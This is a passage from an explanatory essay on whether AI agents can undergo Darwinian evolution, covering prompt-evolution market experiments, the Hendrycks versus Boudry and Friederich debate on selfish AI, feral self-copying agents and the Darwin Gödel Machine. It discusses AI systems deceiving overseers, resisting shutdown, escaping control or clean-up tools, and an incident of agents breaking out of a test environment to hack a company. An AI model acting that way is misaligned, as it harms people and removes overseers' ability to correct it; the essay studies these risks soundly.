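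The harder formulas required intermediate steps, as complex operations had in Avida. When Cicala and colleagues gave the whole population a single task, it never got beyond the simplest formulas, whichever task they chose. When they used 32 different tasks and opened 5% of pairings to programs from any grid, solutions to easy tasks spread to other grids and became starting points for harder ones. But programs solved more of the hard tasks when the researchers' own software copied them, because they could then use all 32 bytes for calculation. People who want capable software may therefore do better to copy programs themselves than to let them evolve ways to reproduce.

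All the tasks were of one kind, and the 32-byte limit restricted how complex a solution could become. Agents that run on language models can inherit pages of written instructions, which leaves far more room for complexity.

### Language models that inherit advice

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studthe question of whether groups of AI agents become more cooperative over generations. Twelve agents each start with 10 units of a resource and play 12 rounds of a game. In each round they form pairs, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give to the other, who receives twice that amount. If everyone is generous, everyone ends up richer, but an agent can do better in the short run by keeping what it has. Agents see how generous their partner was in the previous round, along with some information about earlier partners, so they can give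 less to selfish agents.

After the game, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write modified versions for themselves. Vallinder and Hughes ran each experiment for ten generations and repeated it five times for each of three models.

Average wealth, which reflects cooperation, rose clearly across generations only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in only three of its five runs. In those three, the first generation had given away at least 50% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation fails if it starts below some threshold, but five runs are too few to confirm this. With GPT-4o, wealth fell slightly in every run. All three models are now old, so the differences between them are weak evidence about current systems.

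Selection may not explain the rise in cooperation. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. This is the copying bias in the Price equation's second term, and it could have made the Claude population more generous even if the survivors had been chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they couldn't rule this out. The agents also knew from their instructions that the best-performing half would survive, so they could plan for it.

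### A market for arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment that made such planning impossible and measured the bias separately. Each run had 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936), with new five-digit numbers each time.

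In two of the three conditions, agents took part in a market. They started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. The accuracy market fined them 500 for each wrong answer. The token market had no fine for wrong answers, but charged 1 unit each for tokens, the fragments of words and numbers in which a model writes.

Agents whose balance fell below zero left the population. To replace each one, the experiment's software chose a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the parent's prompt. Claude was told to vary the prompt, but not what would make a prompt successful. In a third, neutral condition, there were no payments, and each round the software removed two agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of randomly chosen agents.

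Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times. The averages were:

| Condition | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 | Tokens per answer in round 1 | Tokens per answer in round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Both markets removed typical early agents quickly. In the accuracy market, an agent gained 100 units for a right answer and lost 400 for a wrong one, so it had to be right 80% of the time to break even. A typical early agent was right 37% of the time, so it lost an average of 215 units a round and could expect to go bankrupt after about five rounds. In the token market, an agent broke even at 100 tokens, but a typical early agent used 309 and also lasted about five rounds.

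Prompts in the accuracy market came to include instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", while those in the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from one of the original 20. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this, because it never happened in the neutral condition, where an average of nearly seven original agents had surviving descendants.

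### What the neutral condition shows

In the neutral condition, an agent's accuracy did not affect whether it survived or reproduced. Chance could make accuracy rise in one run and fall in another, but these changes should roughly cancel out over many runs. A consistent rise would therefore suggest that rewriting prompts tends to improve accuracy even without selection, perhaps by adding instructions to work carefully.

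Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, but the change varied so much between runs that it was not statistically significant after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for making 12 comparisons. There may still have been a bias, since a rise of 29 percentage points is large and ten runs may be too few to confirm it.

The fairest test of selection is therefore to compare each market's final result with that of the neutral condition, rather than with the market's own first round. The accuracy market finished 27 points above the neutral condition, less than half of its total rise of 57 points. The token market finished 57 points below the neutral condition, so selection there overcame any tendency of the rewriting to improve accuracy. Both differences were significant, as was the token market's lower token use. The accuracy market's higher token use was not significant, so selection may have had little to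 do with it.

The comparison may even underestimate selection for accuracy. The neutral condition replaced two agents per round, while the accuracy market replaced only 0.74 on average, so prompts in the neutral condition were rewritten more often and had more chances to accumulate a bias.

### Why accuracy fell when nobody charged for it

Accuracy fell in the token market because it was correlated with token use, not because the market directly rewarded inaccuracy. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between average accuracy and average token use was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It was about as strong within each condition, including the neutral one, so selection had not created it.

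This is probably because the model multiplies large numbers more reliably when it writes out the steps. Pilgrim and colleagues had turned off the model's separate thinking mode and gave it no calculator, so using fewer tokens usually meant writing out fewer steps. Accuracy was therefore more like the guts of the guppies, which became smaller when the fish were bred for larger brains, than like the inert trait in Godfrey-Smith's example.

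The link between accuracy and token use need not hold for other tasks or models. An agent with a calculator could answer briefly and correctly, so penalizing it for using tokens would do little harm. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already expected accuracy to rise with token use. Developers will not always know in advance which traits are linked. For example, Pilgrim and colleagues mention the finding that training models to write insecure code can make them behave badly in unrelated ways.

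The agents needed no information about the selection they were under. They had no memory of earlier rounds and got no feedback. Neither they nor the model that rewrote the prompts had any information about payments or bankruptcy. If a rewrite happened to discourage written working, the agent with that prompt used fewer tokens, stayed solvent longer and was more likely to become a parent. Vallinder and Hughes's agents could have become more cooperative by reasoning about the game, but these agents lacked the information to adapt that way.

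The result resembles reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score without doing the intended task. But reward hacking usually involves a system that has learned to pursue its score, and these agents had never seen a score. Someone inspecting an agent's reasoning would have found no plan to cheat, even though its prompt explicitly told it not to show any working.

Buyers who check answers could change the outcome. With the accuracy market's fine of 500, the final agents from that market would pay an average of 30 units a round, and the silent agents from the token market would pay 450. The accurate agents also use 283 more tokens. In a market with both the fine and a charge for tokens, they would do better than the silent agents if a token cost less than about 1.5 units. Pilgrim and colleagues did not test such a market, and evolution in it might produce other kinds of agent. They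 note that most real AI systems limit or charge for tokens, and that in some fields people can't or don't check the results.

### From closed worlds to open ones

These experiments make it hard to argue that software can evolve only if someone writes the copying code, or that selection affects only the traits a market pays for. One clear case is enough to refute such claims. It is much harder to infer how often such evolution would occur elsewhere, because the researchers set up their worlds to make evolution possible. Ray designed a language that tolerated mutation. Pilgrim and colleagues used a pilot study to adjust the rewriting instructions, the population size and the number of rounds.

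The researchers also supplied everything the programs needed. Pilgrim and colleagues compare their design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic measure of fitness, because their software removed bankrupt agents and copied profitable ones. In this breeder setting, the breeder applied a fixed rule and never looked at the answers. A company that automatically copied its most profitable agents could be in a similar position, but it would probably notice if 90% of the answers were wrong and customers complained.

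Closed worlds can also make evolution look less powerful than it is. A 32-byte program has little room for new abilities. An agent whose only tool submits a number can't discover a new source of income, try to obtain computing power, or interfere with the software that selects which agents to copy. Agents with web browsers and cloud accounts have far more ways to affect how often they are copied, and these experiments can't show which ones selection would favour.

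Ray kept his world closed partly for safety. He warned that programs evolving in the machine code of real computers might become viruses that were hard to eradicate because their code kept changing. On his simulated computer, the programs were only data and posed no more danger than a text file.

A closed world is also much easier to correct than the internet. Ofria could pause his population, examine any organism and change the rules, and he still needed three attempts to stop replication rates from rising. His final solution required him to follow every lineage and delete organisms as they appeared. Rana and Singh's proposed lineage records would give investigators some of the same information about AI agents, but only for agents whose developers kept the records. Investigators would have to look for the other agents while the internet kept running.

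## Would competition make AIs selfish, or would human selection keep them tame?

In the token market, selection for cheap agents also produced wrong answers, which nobody wanted. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition between companies and between armies will likewise give AIs in general an unwanted trait, selfishness. His critics reply that people choose which AIs to copy, much as breeders choose which dogs to mate, and breeders have made dogs friendlier than wolves.

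### Competition and selfishness

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both premises are true, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

He defends the first premise by describing how companies might hand over control. A company starts by giving an AI agent small tasks and checking the results. After months without a mistake, it drops the checks to save money, and later it gives the agent vaguer goals, a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse lose business to those that agree, and companies with weaker agents copy the stronger agents. The agents that compete best would then spread, whatever their designers had intended.

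Hendrycks also sees a long trend towards less human control. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, and its decisions were much harder to explain. Language models then acquired skills that their developers had not predicted. This history is good evidence that developers will accept a less transparent system if it performs better, but it doesn't show that the systems became more selfish.

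Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an individual or its relatives to propagate, often at the expense of others, even without selfish intention. Male lions often kill a rival's cubs, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner, so a gene for sparing the cubs would be passed on less often. An AI that takes over someone's job can be selfish in this sense even if it has no aim beyond doing the job.

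*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, defines selfish traits differently, as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. One example is an AI that helps people develop more intelligent AIs that are harder to understand. The difference matters because selection favours only traits that lead to more copies. An AI adviser could gain great influence over a government without anyone copying it, in which case selection would not favour the traits that made it influential.

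Some traits that could help an AI spread, such as accuracy and efficiency, are harmless, but Hendrycks worries about others. People may adopt an AI that seems useful only because it tells them what they want to hear. They may also replace an AI that is easy to remove but keep one their business depends on so heavily that switching it off would be disruptive.

He expects agents told "don't get caught breaking the law" to outperform agents that must never break it, because they have more options. Whether they would also spread depends on how often people catch them. Suppose the less scrupulous agents earn enough to leave 10% more copies in each generation than the law-abiding ones, but their owners detect and delete a share $p$ of them before they are copied. The ratio of less scrupulous to law-abiding agents is then multiplied by $1.1(1-p)$ each generation. If owners catch more than about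 9% of the less scrupulous agents, selection favours the law-abiding ones.

Hendrycks expects AI to evolve very quickly, because AIs could eventually build and alter other AIs many times an hour. Selection among models is much slower while people develop them. If each generation of models took three months, a variant with a 10% advantage would need 145 generations, or about 36 years, to grow from one in a million to half the population. Prompts and agent configurations change faster, so competition would probably affect them first.

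In the 2023 paper, Hendrycks accepts that worldwide coordination could prevent the competition that selection depends on. He put the danger more strongly in his 2024 slides, *Introduction to ML Safety*, where he called some misalignment (a conflict between what AIs do and what people want) "inevitable given natural selection". His premises do not support that conclusion, because the first is only that selection may become dominant.

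### Would AIs be kind to people or to each other?

Natural selection also produces cooperation. Vampire bats feed hungry members of their group, and worker ants raise the queen's young instead of their own. Hendrycks concludes that most of the processes behind such behaviour would make AIs kind to each other but not to people.

Kin selection favours helping relatives, because relatives tend to carry the same genes. Biologists summarise it in Hamilton's rule, which states that selection favours a helpful act if

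$$rB > C$$

where $C$ is the cost to the helper's reproduction, $B$ is the benefit to the recipient's, and $r$ is how closely the two are related. Hendrycks words the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion fits the correct version. People and AIs share no ancestry, so $r$ is zero and no benefit to a person can make up for a cost to the AI. Two agents that share the same weights are more like identical twins, with $r$ close to 1. Selection could favour one agent helping the other whenever the benefit exceeds the cost, provided that the help led to more copies of what they share.

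Reciprocity can lead even unrelated individuals to cooperate. An individual may help another that is likely to return the favour, or helping may earn it a reputation that leads others to help it. But Hendrycks thinks very capable AIs would have little to gain from cooperating with people, just as people rarely cooperate with ravens.

At present, though, AIs depend on people for electricity and computer chips, and people control nearly all of their copying. An AI that displeases its owners can lose all three. Reciprocity would stop protecting people only once AIs could get these things without them. It would fail because people had lost control, so its failure cannot explain how they lost it.

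Selection among groups would help people only if groups that included them did better than groups made up only of AIs. If companies with fewer human employees outcompete the rest, selection among companies works against people. Group selection can also make groups more hostile to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their own troop and viciously attack other troops.

Hendrycks also considers the hope that more intelligent AIs would discover how to behave morally. This requires that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that AIs act on them. If each condition independently had a 70% chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be about 34%. Even a sincerely moral AI might be dangerous. One that wanted to maximise pleasure might decide that people use too much space and energy and that digital minds should replace them.

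### Domesticated AI

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025). They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dog breeding does too, and many breeds are meek and obedient. Aggressive dogs often leave no offspring because people kill them or stop them from breeding.

They accuse Hendrycks of using "natural selection" in two senses. His first premise is plausible if the term covers every process that meets Lewontin's conditions, including selection by people. His second is plausible only if it means blind selection, in which nobody chooses.

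Hendrycks has a partial answer, because he expects competition to weaken people's safety measures and leave more natural forces to determine which AIs survive. The dispute is therefore partly over the factual question of whether companies under pressure from rivals would keep selecting for tameness.

Boudry and Friederich define an animal as domesticated if people decide which individuals breed, and as feral if its population has escaped that control. House cats are at best partly domesticated by this standard, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are still domesticated because people decide which ones to develop and release.

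Domesticated AIs could still be dangerous. An army that bred AIs to kill would be practising domestication, as breeders of fighting dogs do. The claim is only that the traits of a domesticated population depend on what its breeders want, and few breeders want an AI that seeks power for itself.

Boudry and Friederich also argue, using Godfrey-Smith's dimensions, that AI development is a marginal case of Darwinian evolution. In the clearest cases, individuals inherit their traits from a few parents and the population changes in small steps. But AI companies borrow from one another, and engineers can redesign a system from scratch. This argument is less reassuring than the comparison with dogs, because bacteria also acquire genes from one another, which lets drug resistance spread between species.

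The two philosophers consider whether competition could select for dangerous AIs that no company wanted. They point to aviation, which has become much safer even though airlines compete fiercely. Passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it, and accidents damage an airline's reputation. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because the bombing of one of its planes over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed its poor security. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

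Aviation is a favourable comparison because a crash is obvious and kills the airline's own customers. If an AI agent earns money for its owner by deceiving strangers, the owner may never find out, or may not mind. That is closer to pollution, a comparison Hendrycks himself uses. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has so many uses and engineers don't fully understand how it works. They reply that for most of history breeders controlled what they bred without knowing anything about DNA, though experiments sometimes went wrong and produced, for example, poisonous new varieties of potato.

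### Could a breeder be fooled?

Boudry and Friederich argue that deception can't explain how AIs would become selfish in the first place. A clever AI might work out which traits its breeders want and fake them, but it would have a reason to hide selfish motives only if it already had some. For the process to be Darwinian, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without its designers noticing and selecting against the trait. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this.

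Ofria deleted mutant digital organisms that replicated too fast in a test, and the population evolved to replicate slowly only in the test. The organisms had no motives to hide, but his selection produced misleading behaviour anyway. Ofria noticed that something was wrong and eventually fixed it. The case supports both the worry that breeders can select for the appearance of a trait and Boudry and Friederich's expectation that breeders will respond.

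People can respond only if they notice the problem. Ofria could see replication rates rising in his main population, but a company may have no independent measure of how honest its agents are outside the test. It would then see only their test scores improving.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one situation. They would expect AIs to become selfish and resist being switched off if the AIs copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations. They borrow an illustration from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which an army breeds the ultimate soldier by shutting millions of robots inside a vast walled park. The robots fight for control of a factory, and the winners use it to make more robots like themselves.

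### What training selects for

The engineer Eric Drexler also compares AIs to domestic animals in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), but he puts more weight on how developers train them. An animal that doesn't reproduce passes nothing on to later generations, so every inherited trait comes from ancestors that survived long enough to breed. Training instead repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors, and even a bad intermediate version helps determine the next adjustment.

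Developers also choose between architectures, training methods and datasets according to how useful the results are. None of these choices rewards a system for preserving itself. Drexler therefore expects AIs to apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task, without a basic drive to survive or acquire resources.

Another well-known argument that AI could be dangerous relies on the instrumental convergence thesis rather than on evolution. According to the thesis, an AI with almost any final goal would have reason to preserve itself and gain resources, because both would help it reach that goal. Drexler points out that this applies only to systems that act on final goals of their own, and he denies that intelligence alone produces such systems.

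Drexler accepts that AIs can sometimes behave as if they wanted to survive. Language models learn from text written by people who value their lives and sometimes seek power, and a model can reproduce those patterns in the right context. Other possible causes are reinforcement learning (training by reward), designs that give a system lasting goals, and economic pressure on AIs and companies. Drexler thinks developers can correct such behaviour more easily than they could remove a drive that had shaped the whole system.

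Drexler's account fits training better than it fits the market, because the market may reward a model for staying in use and training does not. If customers find a model hard to replace, its maker has a reason to keep it running and to build the next version from it. The features that made it hard to replace would then spread, even though no one had trained the model to protect itself.

Drexler worries less about machines competing to survive than about AIs that become extremely good at pleasing people in ways that harm them, as social media algorithms have done by maximising engagement. An AI that spread by flattering its users while harming them would count as selfish under Hendrycks's definition. Drexler and Hendrycks may therefore expect similar products from an unregulated market, but they disagree about whether those products would have their own aims and resist being replaced.

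### Danger before human-level intelligence

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels introduced the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings in *Evolvable AI*, an article in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They argue that current trends could soon produce AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution. According to The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, they regard selfish behaviour as the default in an ecosystem setting. One of their examples is Tierra, where parasites evolved without anyone designing them.

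They also argue that such systems could be dangerous well before they matched human intelligence. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it manipulates the mammals it infects. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that AIs and people depend on some of the same resources. A population of self-copying programs that kept growing would eventually take resources that people need, even if none of them was intelligent.

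Rabies is a good reason not to treat human-level intelligence as the point at which danger begins. It is less informative about how quickly such danger could evolve, because viruses had enormous populations and a very long time to evolve. An AI population without those advantages would need some way to make up for them. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research names two, inheritance of what earlier AIs had learned and improvement by design, both of which Farmer and Belin had expected to speed up artificial evolution.

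Müller and colleagues compare trying to control evolving AI to using antibiotics. Unless the control is perfect, it selects for whatever can escape it. Suppose a billion self-copying agents are on the internet, and one in a million is resistant to a clean-up tool that deletes 99% of the others each time it runs. Each run multiplies the ratio of resistant to ordinary agents by 100. After three runs, only about 2,000 agents are left, but half of them are resistant.

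Population size matters a lot. A population of a thousand agents would probably contain no resistant ones, and the same imperfect tool would soon eliminate it unless resistance arose in the meantime. Boudry points out in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that people have rarely eradicated an infectious disease. But they eradicated smallpox with a vaccine that did not protect everyone. Imperfect control can therefore succeed, but it has a much better chance if it starts early.

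### Is intelligence like milk yield?

Müller and colleagues think comparing AIs to domestic animals is falsely reassuring. Breeders selected cows for milk and sheep for wool, and neither trait helps an animal escape. Developers select AIs for cognitive ability, which could reduce the advantage that lets people control them.

In an essay written in reply, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry points out that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance or self-preservation must come either from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

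Control depends on both an AI's inclination to escape and its ability to do so. The program in the chess example gains neither by getting better at chess. But an agent that gets better at using computers becomes more able to escape, as rising success rates in tests of self-replication show, even if its inclination stays the same. Boudry also lists fewer possible causes of self-preserving behaviour than Drexler, whom he cites with approval. Drexler allows that imitation of human text, training by reward or economic pressure could produce it.

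Müller and colleagues also object that no single breeder controls AI. Anyone can download an open-weight model and alter it, and users, hobbyists and criminals all affect which versions spread. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than animal breeding. Boudry answers that dogs and crops also had thousands of independent breeders, who often selected without a plan. He expects people with different aims to breed different kinds of AI, which would make it less likely that all AIs became selfish in the same way.

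Independent breeders can still push a population in one direction if they share a preference. Sheepdogs and lapdogs differ in most ways, but both are tame because nearly all their breeders wanted tame dogs. If most buyers of AI agents want agents that need little supervision, that trait could spread across otherwise very different agents.

Developers may also select for one trait and their customers for another. A developer can train a model to be docile, but a social media platform can then keep the versions that hold users' attention, and a criminal can keep those that write the best malicious code. To Boudry, these AIs are still domesticated but have irresponsible breeders, much like cigarettes that tobacco companies designed to be addictive. Calling them domesticated helps identify who is responsible, but it makes little difference to the people harmed.

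### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry sent PNAS a short version of his objections, and Müller and colleagues replied on 2 July 2026. Boudry answered the reply in an essay, *What Does AI Want?* By then, both sides agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but they disagreed about how well breeding works, how close the danger is, and what to do in the meantime.

Müller and colleagues argue that breeders of complex AIs will be able to judge them only by their behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. Even if a system passes 10,000 realistic tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a system performing a million tasks a day would fail about 300 times daily.

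Boudry agrees that this carries some risk, but points out that breeders judged animals by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years before anyone understood genetics. Two differences between software and dogs weaken this reply. A flaw in a widely used model is present in every copy, so it can affect far more people than a flaw in one dog. Developers also select models for doing well on tests of abilities that could help the models mislead the tester, which breeders did not do with animals.

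Another disagreement is about deception. Müller and colleagues argue that an AI that can deceive has leverage over people, whether the ability evolved or came from training. The AI could use that leverage to gain other abilities, including copying itself with heritable variation, which could turn a breeder setting into an ecosystem setting.

Boudry denies that language models really deceive anyone. A moth whose wing pattern fools birds leaves more copies of the genes for that pattern. But according to Boudry, a model's future copies do not depend on how well it deceives, and its apparent lies only imitate human behaviour in its training text. In his earlier essay, he argued that deception reduces a model's fitness, because companies train later versions to avoid it.

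Müller and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on the model having anything to gain. If an agent persuades an engineer to give it a password, it has the password regardless of what produced its words. Boudry's point is more useful for predicting whether deception will increase over generations, because that requires deceptive variants to leave more copies than honest ones. Flattery could spread this way if users preferred flattering models and developers trained new versions on users' ratings. Rana and Singh likewise warn that deception becomes more serious if deceptive variants can persist, combine and spread from one deployment to another.

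Müller and colleagues cite the self-replication experiments in discussing how near the danger is. They also argued in their April article that some development methods are moving closer to an ecosystem setting. Their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model rewrites coding agents and the software keeps promising versions. Boudry responds that the agents are still domesticated because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring.

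In their April article, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment", a reference to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, whereas people have always controlled AI's reproduction. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant the comparison to be about regulation. They think people knew before 2020 how new diseases could pass from animals to humans and could have regulated the routes more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, and expects feral AIs to be just as hard to predict.

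A reader of Boudry's essay pointed to a more recent event, in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The reader saw this as evidence that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI had collapsed. But people had set the agents running, so they were still domesticated if the test is who controls reproduction. The incident is better evidence for Boudry and Friederich's warning that a domesticated AI can be dangerous. It also weakens Boudry's description of AIs as systems that wait for input, since an agent can do a lot of harm between instructions.

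Finally, Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle as stated in the 1992 Rio Declaration. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against threats of serious or irreversible damage. They argue that because the possible harms of AI include the collapse of society, policy must address the worst outcome that experts consider possible.

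Boudry replies that the principle covers the harms of a new technology but not the harms of doing without it. Opposition to nuclear power, for instance, led to more deaths from air pollution. This objection works better against planning for the worst expert forecast at any cost than against the Rio Declaration, which explicitly mentions cost. Boudry also accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may need a stricter rule, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

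### Who controls the copying

The ban would not settle a larger disagreement about how much control people need over AI reproduction. Müller and colleagues want that control to be centralised, "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Few AI systems meet that standard today. Anyone can copy an open-weight model without asking its developer, so centralised control would mean restricting such models as well as agents that copy themselves.

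Boudry and Friederich also want people to stay in control of copying, but their optimism further requires that people foresee, at least roughly, what they are selecting for. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder pursues a definite aim, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like and change the breed without meaning to. A company that automatically copies its most profitable agents controls their reproduction completely, but it may have little idea which traits it is spreading. Hendrycks expects competition to make such arrangements normal, and eventually to give AIs the job of developing their successors.

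People would also have to keep control indefinitely, because one successful escape could be enough to start a feral population. If the chance of such an escape were 2% a year, the chance of at least one within 50 years would be about 64%. Boudry himself finds it plausible that some AIs will go feral eventually, either by accident or because someone releases them on purpose.

Boudry does not expect this to end in catastrophe. Computer viruses and security software have competed for decades without either side winning, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He thinks well-behaved AIs would help people hunt down feral ones. A reader of his essay adds that AIs descended from docile ancestors might stay fairly docile, since feral dogs still wag their tails and are less hostile to people than wolves.

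Inherited docility might not last. In the tests of self-replication, one model refused most requests to copy itself, and a less skilled model that never refused would have spread faster. Selection in a feral population would therefore favor models that don't refuse. Software could also go through far more generations in a few years than dogs have while breeding freely, which would give it more chances to lose its docility.

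The comparison with parasites also holds only while feral AIs need people. The myxoma virus became milder because a strain that killed its rabbit too quickly was less likely to spread to another. Feral AIs would at first depend on computers and power stations that people maintain, so variants that did too much damage could destroy their own surroundings. Competitors for the same resources have no such reason for restraint. Boudry notes that humans drove several large animal species to extinction, but he treats this as an exception because people were so much more intelligent than their prey. He expects feral AIs to face domesticated AIs of comparable ability, which would have to stay capable and loyal for as long as the feral ones survived.

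## What changes when the agents can modify themselves?

Breeders and markets shape AI agents from outside. An agent that could rewrite its own code, or train its own successor, would also influence its own evolution. It might adapt far faster than natural selection allows, or it might stop its goals from evolving by making every successor pursue exactly the goals it has now.

### Three ways to adapt

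Lo and Zhao study the gain in speed with a mathematical model in which every member of a lineage chooses one of two actions, and the environment determines which action succeeds. For example, birds might nest either in a valley or on a ridge, where valley nests produce young only in dry years and ridge nests only in wet years. A lineage that always nests in the valley dies out in the first wet year. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if its choices match the odds, so when 60% of years are dry, 60% of its birds should nest in the valley.

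Let $p$ be the probability of a dry year and $f$ the probability that a bird nests in the valley. Growth regret is the growth a lineage loses by behaving with probability $f$ when $p$ is best:

$$R_p(f)=p\ln\frac{p}{f}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

With $p=0.6$ and $f=0.4$, the regret is 0.6 × 0.405 − 0.4 × 0.405, or about 0.081. Regret is a difference in the logarithm of growth, so over the long run a lineage with the best behaviour grows about 8.4% more per generation than this one. For small errors, regret rises roughly with the square of the error.

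In Lo and Zhao's main example, the environment has just changed and the best behaviour has moved from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already behaves the new way, and the rest still behave the old way.

In the Darwinian version, inherited behaviour never changes, so the population adapts only as the rare type spreads. Regret falls to 1% of its starting value when the average error falls to about a tenth of its own, which requires roughly 90% of the population to be of the new type. The new type's odds therefore have to rise about 90,000-fold, which takes around 140 generations at 8.4% growth per generation. Lo and Zhao's simulations give 145, which matches the earlier example of a variant with a 10% advantage only by coincidence.

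The second version is named after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. In this version, individuals learn and their offspring inherit the improvement. If each generation closes 10% of the remaining gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour, the gap shrinks to a tenth of its original size in 22 generations, even if no individual had the best behaviour at the start.

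In the third version, which Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, agents also generate variants of themselves. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to half. An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as before.

| Mechanism | Generations to cut regret to 10% | To 1% | To 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection among fixed types | 125 | 145 | 160 |
| Inherited learning | 11 | 22 | 33 |
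| Agent-directed, 1 variant | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| Agent-directed, 10 variants | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

The first step of selection, while the best type is still rare, takes most of the time. Once that type is common, selection is not much slower than inherited learning.

Agent-directed evolution is faster in Lo and Zhao's model mostly because the model assumes that every variant moves towards the best behaviour, whereas random mutations often do harm. Even with one variant per generation, when the evaluator has nothing to choose between, the time to reach 1% falls from 22 generations to 6.2. Lo and Zhao state this assumption openly, and it may be reasonable for an agent that understands its own code, but the model provides no evidence that it is.

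Inherited learning also has to be fast enough to help. If it closes only 1% of the gap per generation, the population needs 223 generations, longer than with selection alone. Slow learning weakens selection because the majority improves just enough to erode the best type's advantage before that type becomes common.

An agent whose only goal is speed should generate as many variants as it can. If generating variants uses resources, Lo and Zhao find that the agent should generate more of them when it learns slowly, when each variant uses few resources, or when each variant can make more progress. On very hard problems, it may do best not to search at all.

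### Adapting to the wrong target

Lo and Zhao then give the evaluator a wrong target, so that it prefers variants close to 0.55 although 0.6 is still best. The agents approach 0.55 as quickly as they would have approached 0.6, covering about nine tenths of the distance in some six generations. Generating more variants gets them there sooner. Their scores keep improving, but their true regret settles at about 0.005 instead of falling to zero.

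Natural selection can correct the error, because reproduction still depends on the real environment. But the individuals that behave correctly now have an advantage of only about 0.5% per generation. If they start at one in 10,000, they need about 1,800 generations to reach half the population. With a target of 0.5, which is further from the truth, they would need about 460. So a slightly wrong evaluator does less damage per generation than a very wrong one, but selection takes longer to correct it.

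The correction also requires some agents that never followed the faulty evaluator. If every agent followed it, selection would have no better agents to favour, because the model leaves out mutation.

Another difficulty in applying this result to AI is that the model treats the behaviour that makes a lineage grow fastest as the right one. In the token market, selection acted on what agents really earned and spent, and the agents that spread were those that gave wrong answers. Selection on real outcomes restores whatever spreads best, which may not be what people wanted.

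### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, an early design for a self-improving program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

The system starts with one coding agent, which runs on a language model and has tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the software picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent examines records of its own test performance, proposes an improvement and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent. The software tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

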